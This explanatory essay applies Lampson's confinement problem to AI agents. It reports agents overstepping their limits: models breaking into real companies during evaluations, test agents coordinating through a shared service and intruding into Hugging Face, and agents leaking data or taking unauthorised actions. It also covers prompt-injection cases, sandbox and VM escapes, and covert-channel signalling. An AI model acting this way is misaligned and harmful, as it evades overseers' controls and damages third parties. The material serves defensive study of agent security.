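# Confinement of AI agents whose outputs must reach people

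## The confinement problem and the tool-using agent

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to let a program work on private data while ensuring that it passes the data to nobody except its caller. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described it in 1973, when many people shared one large computer and might want to run each other's programs. The problem has returned with AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it can request tool calls (opening a file, searching the web, sending an email) and read their results before it answers. Agents are useful largely because people give them private data to work on, and their answers have to reach people, so cutting off the output can't solve the problem.

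### Customer, service and owner

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes three parties: a customer who has some data, a service, which is a program that the customer wants to run on the data but did not write, and the service's owner, who controls the program and may want to keep its workings secret. With a typical service, such as a tax calculator, the customer must enter an income and the owner must send a bill, but the owner should not learn the income. Designers in 1973 already knew how to stop a borrowed program from opening files that the customer had not granted it. Confinement concerns the data that the customer must give the service for it to work.

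The service can still harm the customer in two ways, by doing its job badly or by leaking the customer's data. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program. But a customer who gets a wrong result can at least use it as evidence when claiming restitution. A leak leaves no such evidence, because the output and the bill are correct and "there will generally be no indication" that the data has gone anywhere. Customers therefore cannot learn from experience which services leak, and any protection has to be in place before the program runs.

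Detecting a leak still takes deliberate work. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos put canary tokens in two million prompts to AI services. These tokens are fake secrets that exist nowhere else, so any use of one reveals a leak. This uncovered three breaches at providers. According to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), a German account of the study, the earliest break-in dated back to mid-July 2026, and none of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. A customer who had sent those providers real passwords would not have had this way of detecting the leak.

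Lampson wanted to confine any program, including one written to leak information. He did not promise that every program would still work under confinement, and he accepted that the system might trap one that tried to escape.

### Three kinds of channel

To give readers some intuition, Lampson listed ways a service could get data to its owner and sorted them into three categories.

Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. The service might write to a permanent file in the owner's directory, write to a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears, or send a message to the owner's program. File locks are a much less obvious channel. Many systems refuse to open a file for one program while another is writing to it, so the lock acts as a shared bit that one program can set and the other can test.

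Legitimate channels are outputs the service is meant to produce. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner has to see it, and its exact amount can encode information about the customer's data.

Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended for communication. A service that alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the change. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson observed that suitable coding will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

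The categories have changed slightly since Lampson, who classed the lock as a storage channel. Later usage, as in the Purdue University lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, has a category of covert storage channels, in which something like a visible file name carries the message. For an agent, the important distinction is between wanted outputs and unwanted side effects, because a designer can try to suppress the side effects but has to keep the outputs.

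### Lampson's rules

The first rule is that a confined program must have no memory from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect the customer's data, wait for its owner to call, and then hand the data over. Lampson thought this rule was easy to satisfy with the programming languages of the day.

Given that, one further rule is enough to guarantee confinement. Under total isolation, a confined program makes no calls on any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that the program causes. Lampson, who stated the rule, called it "quite impractical". Programs depend on the operating system (he called it the supervisor) for nearly everything, and even an innocent-looking request to it can leak information, as the lock shows. Some transfers of control also happen without an explicit request. Reading from a disk, moving memory to and from the disk, and sharing the processor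 with other programs all involve the supervisor and affect the load that other programs can observe.

Lampson therefore relaxed the restriction with a transitivity rule, which lets a confined program call other programs as long as each is either trusted or confined. "Trusted" means that the customer believes the program will neither leak the data nor help its caller leak it. The supervisor has to be trusted because nothing beneath it can confine it. Lampson thought a supervisor could close the storage channels by fairly simple means, although finding every kind of storage is hard. For instance, if somebody wants to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor can give the confined program a copy, so the writer never learns that anyone was reading the file.

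Masking requires that the caller be able to determine everything the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels. This lets customers write their own bills, which Lampson said sounds absurd, but firms that buy by purchase order already do roughly this. The buyer works out the price from the vendor's published specifications, and the vendor may refuse the order.

Covert channels also require a last rule, enforcement. The supervisor must make the program's side effects match what the caller specified, even if that means slowing the program down or adding disk reads it doesn't need. Because this may waste a lot of machine time, Lampson allowed a less wasteful option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry.

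These rules guarantee confinement only if the list of channels is complete and the supervisor is trustworthy. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his own examples as complete for the sake of a plausibility argument.

### How an agent works

Suppose a manager uses a language model assistant to write a one-page weekly report on staffing and costs. Every Friday, the assistant opens a salary file that only the manager and the payroll office may read. It also reads the week's emails from outside contractors and job applicants. It then writes the report, which the manager reads and forwards to colleagues who may not see the salaries.

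*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such an assistant runs. The application around the model assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next response. The context starts with the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with either ordinary text or a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments. Only the application executes tool calls. It makes or declines the call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop stops when a response contains no tool call, and the user gets that response as the answer.

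On a Friday, the first tool call loads the salary file into the context, and the second loads the strangers' emails. When the model starts writing the report, they are part of one long string of text, and every word it writes can depend on both.

That arrangement makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. A contractor could write a sentence addressed to the assistant instead of the manager, and the model might do what it says. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the term to 2022 and explains why the defence against a similar attack on databases doesn't work for language models. In the database attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the typed text separately, as a value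 that the database engine will never interpret as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. David C concludes that nobody may ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers can eliminate the database attack, and that designers should limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

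Injected text can come from a legitimate company's software as well as from a criminal's email. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer found Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool returning errors that contained instructions for AI agents. The text asked the agent for the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no sign that any agent complied. The developer's checks indicated that the text came from the company's genuine servers, so verifying the source of its data would not have protected an agent.

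Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that it is too narrow to think of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. For example, an email requesting a travel refund may say that the department head has approved it, and that claim may be false. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones, and then it cannot process refunds. When they built emails around false claims of authority, two commercial-style filters for injected text did about as well as chance at telling them from neutral ones. An automated attacker that kept adjusting the claimed circumstances succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that fell for fixed attacks less than 1% of the time. From this they argue informally that no fixed policy can block every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. The argument depends on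 the agent having no independent way to check the claim. The dilemma is much weaker where the agent can look up the approval in a system that outsiders cannot write to, but plenty of ordinary office emails make claims that no such system records.

### Where the agent departs from Lampson's service

The first rule the salary assistant breaks is the one against memory, because it keeps notes so that its weekly report can compare this week with last week. Lampson banned memory because it lets data out after the call is over, but stored text can also let other people influence what the agent does later. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a case in which an outsider persuaded an agent to save in its memory file a link to a document that outsiders could edit. Text added to that document later led the agent to send unauthorised emails and to try to shut down other agents.

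Lampson's transitivity rule is also hard to maintain. Each tool is another program, and under the rule somebody should have decided whether to trust it or confine it, but agents that write software often choose programs themselves. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, on Schneier on Security, reports that researchers published test packages under unclaimed names and received a signal from inside a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed. Coding agents were among the programs that had installed the packages.

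The adversary may also be different for an agent. Lampson feared a service that its owner had written to leak the data its customer supplied. An agent built in good faith may still end up acting for the sender of an email it reads. Lampson's rules restrict what leaves the program but not what it reads.

The agent does have something like an owner in the original sense, since a company that hosts the model receives the entire context at every turn of the loop. Designers mostly assume that this is safe. Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries cannot directly observe what passes to and from the model, and *L3M* (2026), which presents a security framework for agents, lists the model provider's interface as a trusted component. In Lampson's terms, the provider is a trusted program. The breaches Moore found show that this trust was misplaced for some providers.

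Finally, the agent answers in free language. A bill can be reduced to one number that the customer computes, but a manager who had to determine every word of the staffing report would have no use for an assistant. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) applies Lampson's three parties to learnt agents and adds that certification cannot solve the problem either, because nobody can write a complete specification of how such an agent behaves.

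### Three aims under one name

People who want an agent confined may want any of three things. They may want to keep secrets from getting out, as Lampson did. They may want to keep untrusted text from steering the agent. Or they may want the agent to have no effects outside its permitted scope, whatever the reason. A system can achieve one of these aims and fail at another, so a claim that an agent is "confined" means little unless we know which aim is meant.

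Researchers have begun to draw similar distinctions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey, lists confidentiality, the proper treatment of instructions according to their source, and compliance with delegated authority as separate properties, and notes that a single attack may violate several. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) turn this division into three tests. One plants a hostile instruction in a document the agent has to summarise, another puts a different client's secret in the context, and the third uses a tool result that names an action the user's policy forbids. For each test, they count how often the forbidden output appears and subtract how often it appears with harmless text in the same place. This isolates the attacker's influence, as intended, but it also means that the third test cannot detect an agent that takes the forbidden action unprompted,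 since the action would appear equally often in both counts.

An outsider can steer an agent without causing any leak. David C imagines a candidate who hides a line of text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. No secret leaves, and the system has permission to approve candidates, yet the candidate has made the decision. The salary assistant could fail in the same way if a contractor's email got it to recommend renewing the contract. Rules about who may receive which data do not help here. Costa and colleagues say their own confidentiality policy cannot prevent prompt injection by itself and only limits the effect. *L3M* likewise acknowledges that a hijacked model can still do damage within restricted permissions.

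An agent can also leak secrets without an attacker. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and the agent sends sensitive data along with the report. The user asked for the email and chose the recipient. Markovic (2026) reported a larger case in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, in which coding agents put more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations on public pages of the code-hosting site GitHub. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of their changes, but GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images, so the agents created public repositories to hold them. This is a less clear example than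 the email, because creating a public repository was arguably outside the scope of the request.

It is hard to say how often agents disclose confidential information. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that they did so in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. The figure comes from Cyberhaven, a data security company, and the tasks involved publishing something, so it is poor evidence about the rate in ordinary office work.

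An agent can overstep its scope without leaking a secret or following an outsider's instructions. The salary assistant might notice what looks like a typing error in the salary file and correct it. No salary has leaked and no email prompted the change, but someone's pay is now wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, another security vendor's study, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) mentions an Anthropic report of test models taking unauthorised actions on the live internet.

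Work on one aim can even set back another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an ordinary Llama model with a version trained further to resist prompt injection. On a standard collection of injected emails, neither model sent anything it should not have. They then gave both models emails that invited a reply, under a user request that authorised only reading. The ordinary model replied in about 50% of cases and the specially trained one in about 85%. The invitation in the email presumably contributed, so this is not purely a failure of scope. But the injection test alone would not have shown a buyer any difference between the two models.

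The first aim is hard to achieve for the salary assistant even without tools. If the assistant has no network access and cannot send email, the manager will still forward its report, along with whatever the model has put in it.

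## What a sandbox guarantees and what it assumes

An office that wants to keep its salary assistant off the network would normally run it in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, other programs and network addresses a running program can reach. Sandboxes were in use before AI agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes them as a way to run untrustworthy software, such as a game from an unknown developer, with little risk to the rest of the machine.

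An agent's sandbox usually holds the code that its tool calls run. The model runs elsewhere, often on its provider's servers. The results of the tool calls have to get back to the model, so even a very tight sandbox has one opening.

### How the limits work

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes three designs. They differ mainly in how much software the agent's code shares with the rest of the machine.

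The lightest kind of sandbox is a process sandbox. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and a process sandbox gives the kernel rules about which requests to refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer under rules that let it read files, write only inside the project folder, and open no network connections by default. Anthropic added these rules because users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw. With the sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%. The rules do more to protect files from damage than to keep them secret, because the agent can still read widely and secrecy depends on the network rule.

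A container gives a program its own view of the file system and the network, but it normally shares the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a container with gVisor, a program that handles kernel requests in place of the host's kernel. Files in the container last only for the session.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because most office workers cannot judge whether a command is safe to approve.

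The owner also decides which files the code can access. Cowork users select a folder and grant read-only access, full access, or write access without deletion. Their passwords stay on the host, where code in the virtual machine cannot read them.

Network limits work similarly. Vercel, a cloud company, provides sandboxes with three network settings: unrestricted internet access (the default), no outbound access, and an allowlist, which permits access only to listed domains. The salary assistant could run in a virtual machine with read-only copies of the salary file and the week's emails, one folder for its report, and an allowlist containing only the model provider's domain.

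### A conditional guarantee

A sandboxed process can reach only what the owner's policy permits, provided that every access goes through a check and every check applies the policy correctly. This guarantee holds whatever the process attempts, which makes it attractive for language models, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

Security engineers call the program that does the checking a reference monitor, and they call the requirement that nothing bypasses it complete mediation. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends both for agents, with every tool call, file access, network request and new process passing through a checkpoint that the agent cannot alter.

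A sandbox's guarantee covers only what the process can reach. To conclude that the data is confined, so that no unauthorised person gets it, we also have to assume that everything the policy permits is harmless. An allowlist names destinations, but somebody still has to check that each one is trusted or confined, as Lampson's transitivity rule requires.

Relying on a sandbox assumes that nothing bypasses its checks, that the checking software has no exploitable flaw, and that the paths it permits are harmless. Each of these assumptions failed in at least one case in 2026.

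### Accesses that nobody checked

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the simplest failure. To measure how well its models can break into computers, Anthropic gives them a fictional target and a hidden piece of text to retrieve. The models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration that followed a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

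The models reached the real systems of three organisations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

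No model had to break through a barrier. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. A sentence in a prompt cannot enforce a network limit, and this one probably made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. CoSAI recommends testing the boundary before every run, for instance by confirming that there is no outbound connection. Such a test would very likely have caught this error.

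Some checks start too late. In its engineering account, Anthropic mentions three flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which Claude Code acted on material in a project folder before asking whether the user trusted it. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code ask first.

Other checks are incomplete. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings by the security company Pillar about the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Antigravity's process sandbox on Apple computers allowed every operation that its designers had not forbidden. The researchers found operating system features that were missing from the list of forbidden operations and let code run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox had allowed only listed operations, an omission would have blocked something useful instead.

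Designers also deliberately leave some programs outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved some of Cowork's tools from the virtual machine to the host, partly because certain tools have to work with other programs there. The virtual machine no longer limits these tools, and administrators now decide which of them to allow.

### Flaws in the checking software

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a direct test of the assumption that the checking software is sound. A Trail of Bits engineer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox. The model escaped three times. It first used recently disclosed bugs in the host's kernel. After the engineer installed every available update, it used bugs that were already public but whose fixes had not reached the packaged software, or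 that nobody had classed as security bugs. When the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the model found several previously unknown flaws.

This was one machine and one model that had been told to escape, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would try. But it is strong evidence against assuming that a fully updated virtual machine has no flaws an agent could find.

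The amount of software that does the checking also matters. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes Trail of Bits' view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features to attack, including harmless-looking ones such as a display. A reader's comment on that post quotes a further result, in which the model could freeze the host but did not escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine built with security in mind and few features. Trail of Bits added that the model might have escaped with more time.

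Anthropic, by contrast, had found by May 2026 that the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's filters were dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had written itself. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic was describing its own products in use, while Trail of Bits was describing a determined attack on other software three months later. Still, a good record against earlier attackers is weaker evidence of dependability than it used to be.

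CoSAI describes a test of nine leading models against a sandbox with several layers of hardening. Some models found a gap in one of the sandbox's filters that the kernel's documentation had warned about for a decade. Newer models tried more of the standard attacks but did not find this gap. CoSAI thinks safety training may have restrained the newer models, and warns that further training can remove this restraint.

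Checking software can also correctly enforce a bad rule. Pillar found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let some commands run because their names suggested they only read data, although they could do more depending on how the agent used them. Cohen and colleagues list the problem as fixed.

### Harm through a permitted path

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had allowed them to use. OpenAI summarises the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and gives the details in a technical report published the same day, 26 August.

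The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. Because many tasks required extra software, the sandboxes could contact Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory downloaded software from the internet and passed it to the sandboxes.

The problems began well before July. Agents in separate sandboxes were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all write to the service, which gave them what Lampson called a storage channel. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and more agents joined in. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw to make the service contact the internet for them.

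An internal team noted signs of both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant those notes were. On 27 June an alert led staff to a security test in which agents were using the service to communicate, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Heavy traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had identified and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service.

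On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package service, which the controls allowed it to contact.

Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for solutions to their test, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that started its own investigation on 19 July and connected the two events the next day, twelve days after the agents regained internet access and almost eight weeks after they first had it.

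OpenAI concluded that removing an agent's direct internet access is not enough if the agent can reach a shared service that has its own path to the internet. Lampson's transitivity rule would have forbidden this arrangement because the package service was neither confined nor trustworthy.

A permitted service can also leak data while working as intended. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. Anthropic says in its engineering write-up that outsiders reported a way for hidden instructions in a file to make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function available at that address. To fix the problem, it added a proxy that accepts only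 requests with the session's own credentials.

Vercel Sandbox had a similar flaw, although in this case the service was not working as intended. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR disclosed the flaw on 12 October. An agent could get an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one, and the sandbox would detect only the connection to the approved server. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation presents the network filter as a critical tool for preventing such leaks.

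AIR thought the flaw had existed for a long time. It had found no sign of exploitation but could not rule it out, so nobody can say how long a real leak would have gone undetected. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley. In August, Vercel (2026) had offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escapes from its sandbox. The largest single reward was for reading or changing another customer's data, but strong isolation between customers does not prevent the kind of leak this flaw allows.

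For a coding agent, the permitted path may be a file. The agent has to write in the project folder, and in four of Pillar's seven findings, it could get code to run outside the sandbox by changing files there, because programs outside the sandbox, such as code editor extensions, later used those files as settings or ran them. In another finding, which affected three of the tools, the agent could contact a privileged background service that would do things the agent was not allowed to do. Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven problems as fixed. Google accepted both reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the problems difficult to exploit. The researchers' demonstrations show that the paths existed, but not that anyone had used them against a customer.

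Sometimes an agent causes harm through an action the sandbox permits. CoSAI recounts a case from Australia, reported in August 2026, in which a person's agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation through a booking service it was allowed to use. An allowlist could have prevented this only by blocking the service altogether. The agent needed a rule about whose reservations it could change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a related case, in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

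### Bugs to fix or a structural weakness

Some commentators see the year's incidents as ordinary security failures. R Street Institute's *Containment Failure* (2026), by Mark Dalton, argues that sandbox containment is a well-understood, solvable problem, and that AI companies need better architecture and more security staff on their test teams, not more government oversight. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says 30-year-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome.

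A lot of evidence supports this view. Anthropic's test machines should not have been online. OpenAI ignored or misread several warnings. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left a weeks-old kernel flaw unpatched. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

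The events after OpenAI's fixes are a problem for this view. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another by 8 July. The service still sat between capable agents and the internet, even if the new route was just one more bug, and OpenAI eventually removed the service from the research environment. Removing a path is safer than repairing it, but the agents then lose whatever the path was meant to provide.

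A check on where data is going cannot determine what happens to the data after it arrives. This structural argument is sound, but it does not imply that every permitted path will leak or that fixes are pointless. Designers can add more specific checks, as Anthropic did when it began checking credentials as well as addresses. Each such check requires them to understand one more service in detail, and an agent that has to deliver something will always have at least one permitted path left.

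Anthropic's test incidents fit the first reading almost completely, since closing the connection would have solved the problem. The Cowork leak and the gym cancellation fit the second better, because the agent was supposed to use the addresses involved. Explaining the Hugging Face incident requires both readings. The agents exploited bugs, but the bugs mattered so much because they were in a service that the sandbox had to let the agents reach.

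In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will require more investment as agents improve. This seems right for sandboxes. Trail of Bits' model found new flaws about as fast as the engineer could remove the old ones, but it did not break out of the smaller virtual machine.

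OpenAI's main technical response is to use several independent barriers, including separate network limits around each sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines. The benefit depends on the barriers failing independently. If two barriers each failed in one attempt out of a hundred, independently of each other, both would fail in one out of ten thousand. But if both barriers permit traffic to the same service, a flaw in that service can defeat them both.

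### What remains after the sandbox works

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic could have stopped this, for instance by keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't access them.

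The salary file is different, because the assistant cannot write its report without reading it. Suppose the office sets up the sandbox perfectly, so that the assistant can read the salary file but not change it, and can write only to the manager's report folder. Apart from side effects such as timing and load, the manager knows where the data can go. But the sandbox does not check the report's contents. If one engineer joined in March and nothing else changed, a report with the monthly salary totals lets every colleague who reads it work out what the new engineer earns.

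## Covert channels and why they are limited rather than closed

Even in a perfect sandbox, the salary assistant takes some time to finish, puts some load on the machine and calls its tools in some order. If any of this varies with the salaries, an observer may learn about them without opening the file. Side effects like these are covert channels, and a program can also vary them deliberately to send a signal.

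### A definition that widened

Lampson called only side effects such as system load covert, and classed file locks as storage. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, defined the term differently, as he noted in a footnote. He called a channel overt if it runs through something people normally regard as a data container, such as a file or a buffer, and covert if it runs through something they don't, such as a file lock, a device-busy flag, or the passing of time. The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers were broader, counting any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information against the system's security policy.

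OpenAI's test agents left notes for one another in a package service, which was a storage channel in Lampson's terms. Later definitions differ on whether such a channel is covert. Kemmerer would call it overt, since a stored note is plainly data, and would place the fault in the access rules. Under the Defense Department's wording it would be covert, because the agents were supposed to be isolated. The narrower definitions are more useful for agents because they separate channels that access rules can close, such as notes in a shared folder, from those they can't, such as signals sent through how long an agent takes to act.

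Kemmerer divided covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, the sender changes an item and the receiver detects the new value. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver needs a clock to notice. Wray (1992) questioned the division and described channels with aspects of both. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen joked that the field would have a modern understanding of the problem if it could work out the difference. His example is a channel that uses the position of a disk's arm. The position is a stored state, but another program learns about it from how the disk serves that program's requests.

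*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) finds no fundamental distinction in theory between storage and timing channels, and keeps the two names only to match the official criteria. A timing channel turns into a storage channel if the sending and receiving programs coordinate through a shared variable instead of a clock. Taking away a program's clock therefore may not help if the program can still see which of two events came first.

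### Why sharing produces a channel

Around 1976, T. H. Van Vleck told his colleague Bob Mullen that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. Van Vleck recounts on Multicians, a site about the Multics operating system, that Mullen came back a few days later with two programs running on a busy shared machine at MIT. One program typed out whatever someone had typed into the other a few seconds earlier, with an occasional X in place of a missing letter. The programs communicated only through the time it took to read from memory.

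Van Vleck concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". If one program's activity changes what another program observes, the first can vary its activity to send a signal. Mullen's programs demonstrated this, but there is much less evidence of hostile use. Millen recalls that people wondered for years whether anyone malicious had tried it, until Bob Morris was asked at a workshop and answered only "Yes".

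Noise slows such a signal but rarely stops it. Suppose the observer reads each bit correctly three times out of four. If the sender repeats the bit three times and the observer goes with the majority, the result is right 84% of the time, and more repetitions raise that figure. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) consider an equally unreliable channel that delivers one bit every seventeen minutes. After about five hours, the observer can be 99% confident of the answer to a yes-or-no question.

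Repetition is a crude code, and information theory gives the limit for the best possible one. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which information can pass with as few errors as the sender wants. For a signal with two values that arrives wrong with probability q, the capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H(q) measures how uncertain the observer remains after seeing the signal. With q at one quarter, the capacity is about 0.19 bits per use. It falls to zero only when q is exactly one half, where the observer can do no better than guess. This is why Lampson expected suitable coding to overcome the noise.

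*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) derives the same formula for a toy computer that stores one bit, which every input from any user flips. The noise comes from the other users. If they do nothing, the channel carries a full bit each time the observer looks. It carries nothing if the number of their inputs is as likely to be odd as even. A designer who relies on a busy machine to hide signals therefore depends on how its other users happen to behave.

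A redesign can remove some channels. Gligor describes an operating system that refuses to delete a folder unless it is empty, so a user can learn from a refusal about files they are not allowed to see. Changing the rule would close the channel but break programs that depend on it. Other channels appear in any design where programs share processors, memory or the connections between them.

### Finding the channels

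Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list every channel, and later methods have not proved him wrong. Kemmerer's method uses a grid with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation the system offers. The analyst marks which operations read each attribute and which modify it. If one program can modify an attribute and another can detect the change, the analyst looks for a way to use that change as a signal. Kemmerer says this step takes imagination and insight. He offers the grid as a way to gain confidence, without guaranteeing that it finds every channel.

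Formal proof has a similar gap, because it covers only what the model represents. Millen had just proved that the core of an experimental operating system satisfied the standard model of secrecy when the system's designer mentioned that a program handling secrets could signal to a less trusted one by using up the disk quota. Some automated tools had the opposite problem and reported channels that did not exist.

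### What the remedies cost

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) shows that copies, Lampson's remedy for the file lock, have their own drawbacks. Its example is a payroll system in which pay is secret and hours worked are not. The payroll program reads the week's hours and acknowledges that it has finished, and the system then resets the hours to zero. A hostile payroll program could signal through the timing of its acknowledgement. Other researchers had proposed blocking the acknowledgement, sending an immediate empty reply in its place and keeping old versions of the hours for payroll to read later. But storage is finite, so the system must eventually delete old versions, perhaps before payroll has read them. Without an acknowledgement, nobody will know if the request never arrived. The proposal therefore closes the channel but may leave some employees with the wrong pay.

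Another remedy is to release results only at fixed times, so that a program that finishes early has to wait. The same idea applies to the processor. Van Vleck notes that the scheduler would have to reserve time for secret work and leave the processor idle when that work didn't need it.

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Lipner suggested virtual time as a way to close the channels that depend on a sense of time. Each program sees a clock that depends only on its own activity, so it can't measure how much other programs have slowed it down. But Purdue University's lecture slides point out that the program's user can still tell time from outside the system. According to the slides, Lipner concluded that closing these channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty and may be impossible where programs share physical resources. A later variant, fuzzy time, randomises the relation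 between the program's clock and real time. Gligor reports that it slowed one system by only 5 to 6%, but it reduces the leak without ending it.

Adding noise can slow a system far more. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database that accepts an update only if every user holding a copy agrees, which lets a hostile user signal by refusing. The system can add noise by making every user refuse at random with probability p. With fifteen users, an update that nobody deliberately refuses then takes 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average. If p is 0.1, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and the update needs about five attempts. Raising p to 0.3 cuts the capacity to about 0.005 bits per attempt, but the update then needs more than 200 attempts.

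Limiting a covert channel does not always reduce performance so much. Moskowitz and Kang also describe a "pump", a buffer that passes messages from a less secret system to a more secret one. It acknowledges each message after a random delay based on how quickly the receiver has been responding. When both sides work at about the same speed, the pump does not reduce performance. The receiver still influences the average delay, so the pump narrows the channel without closing it.

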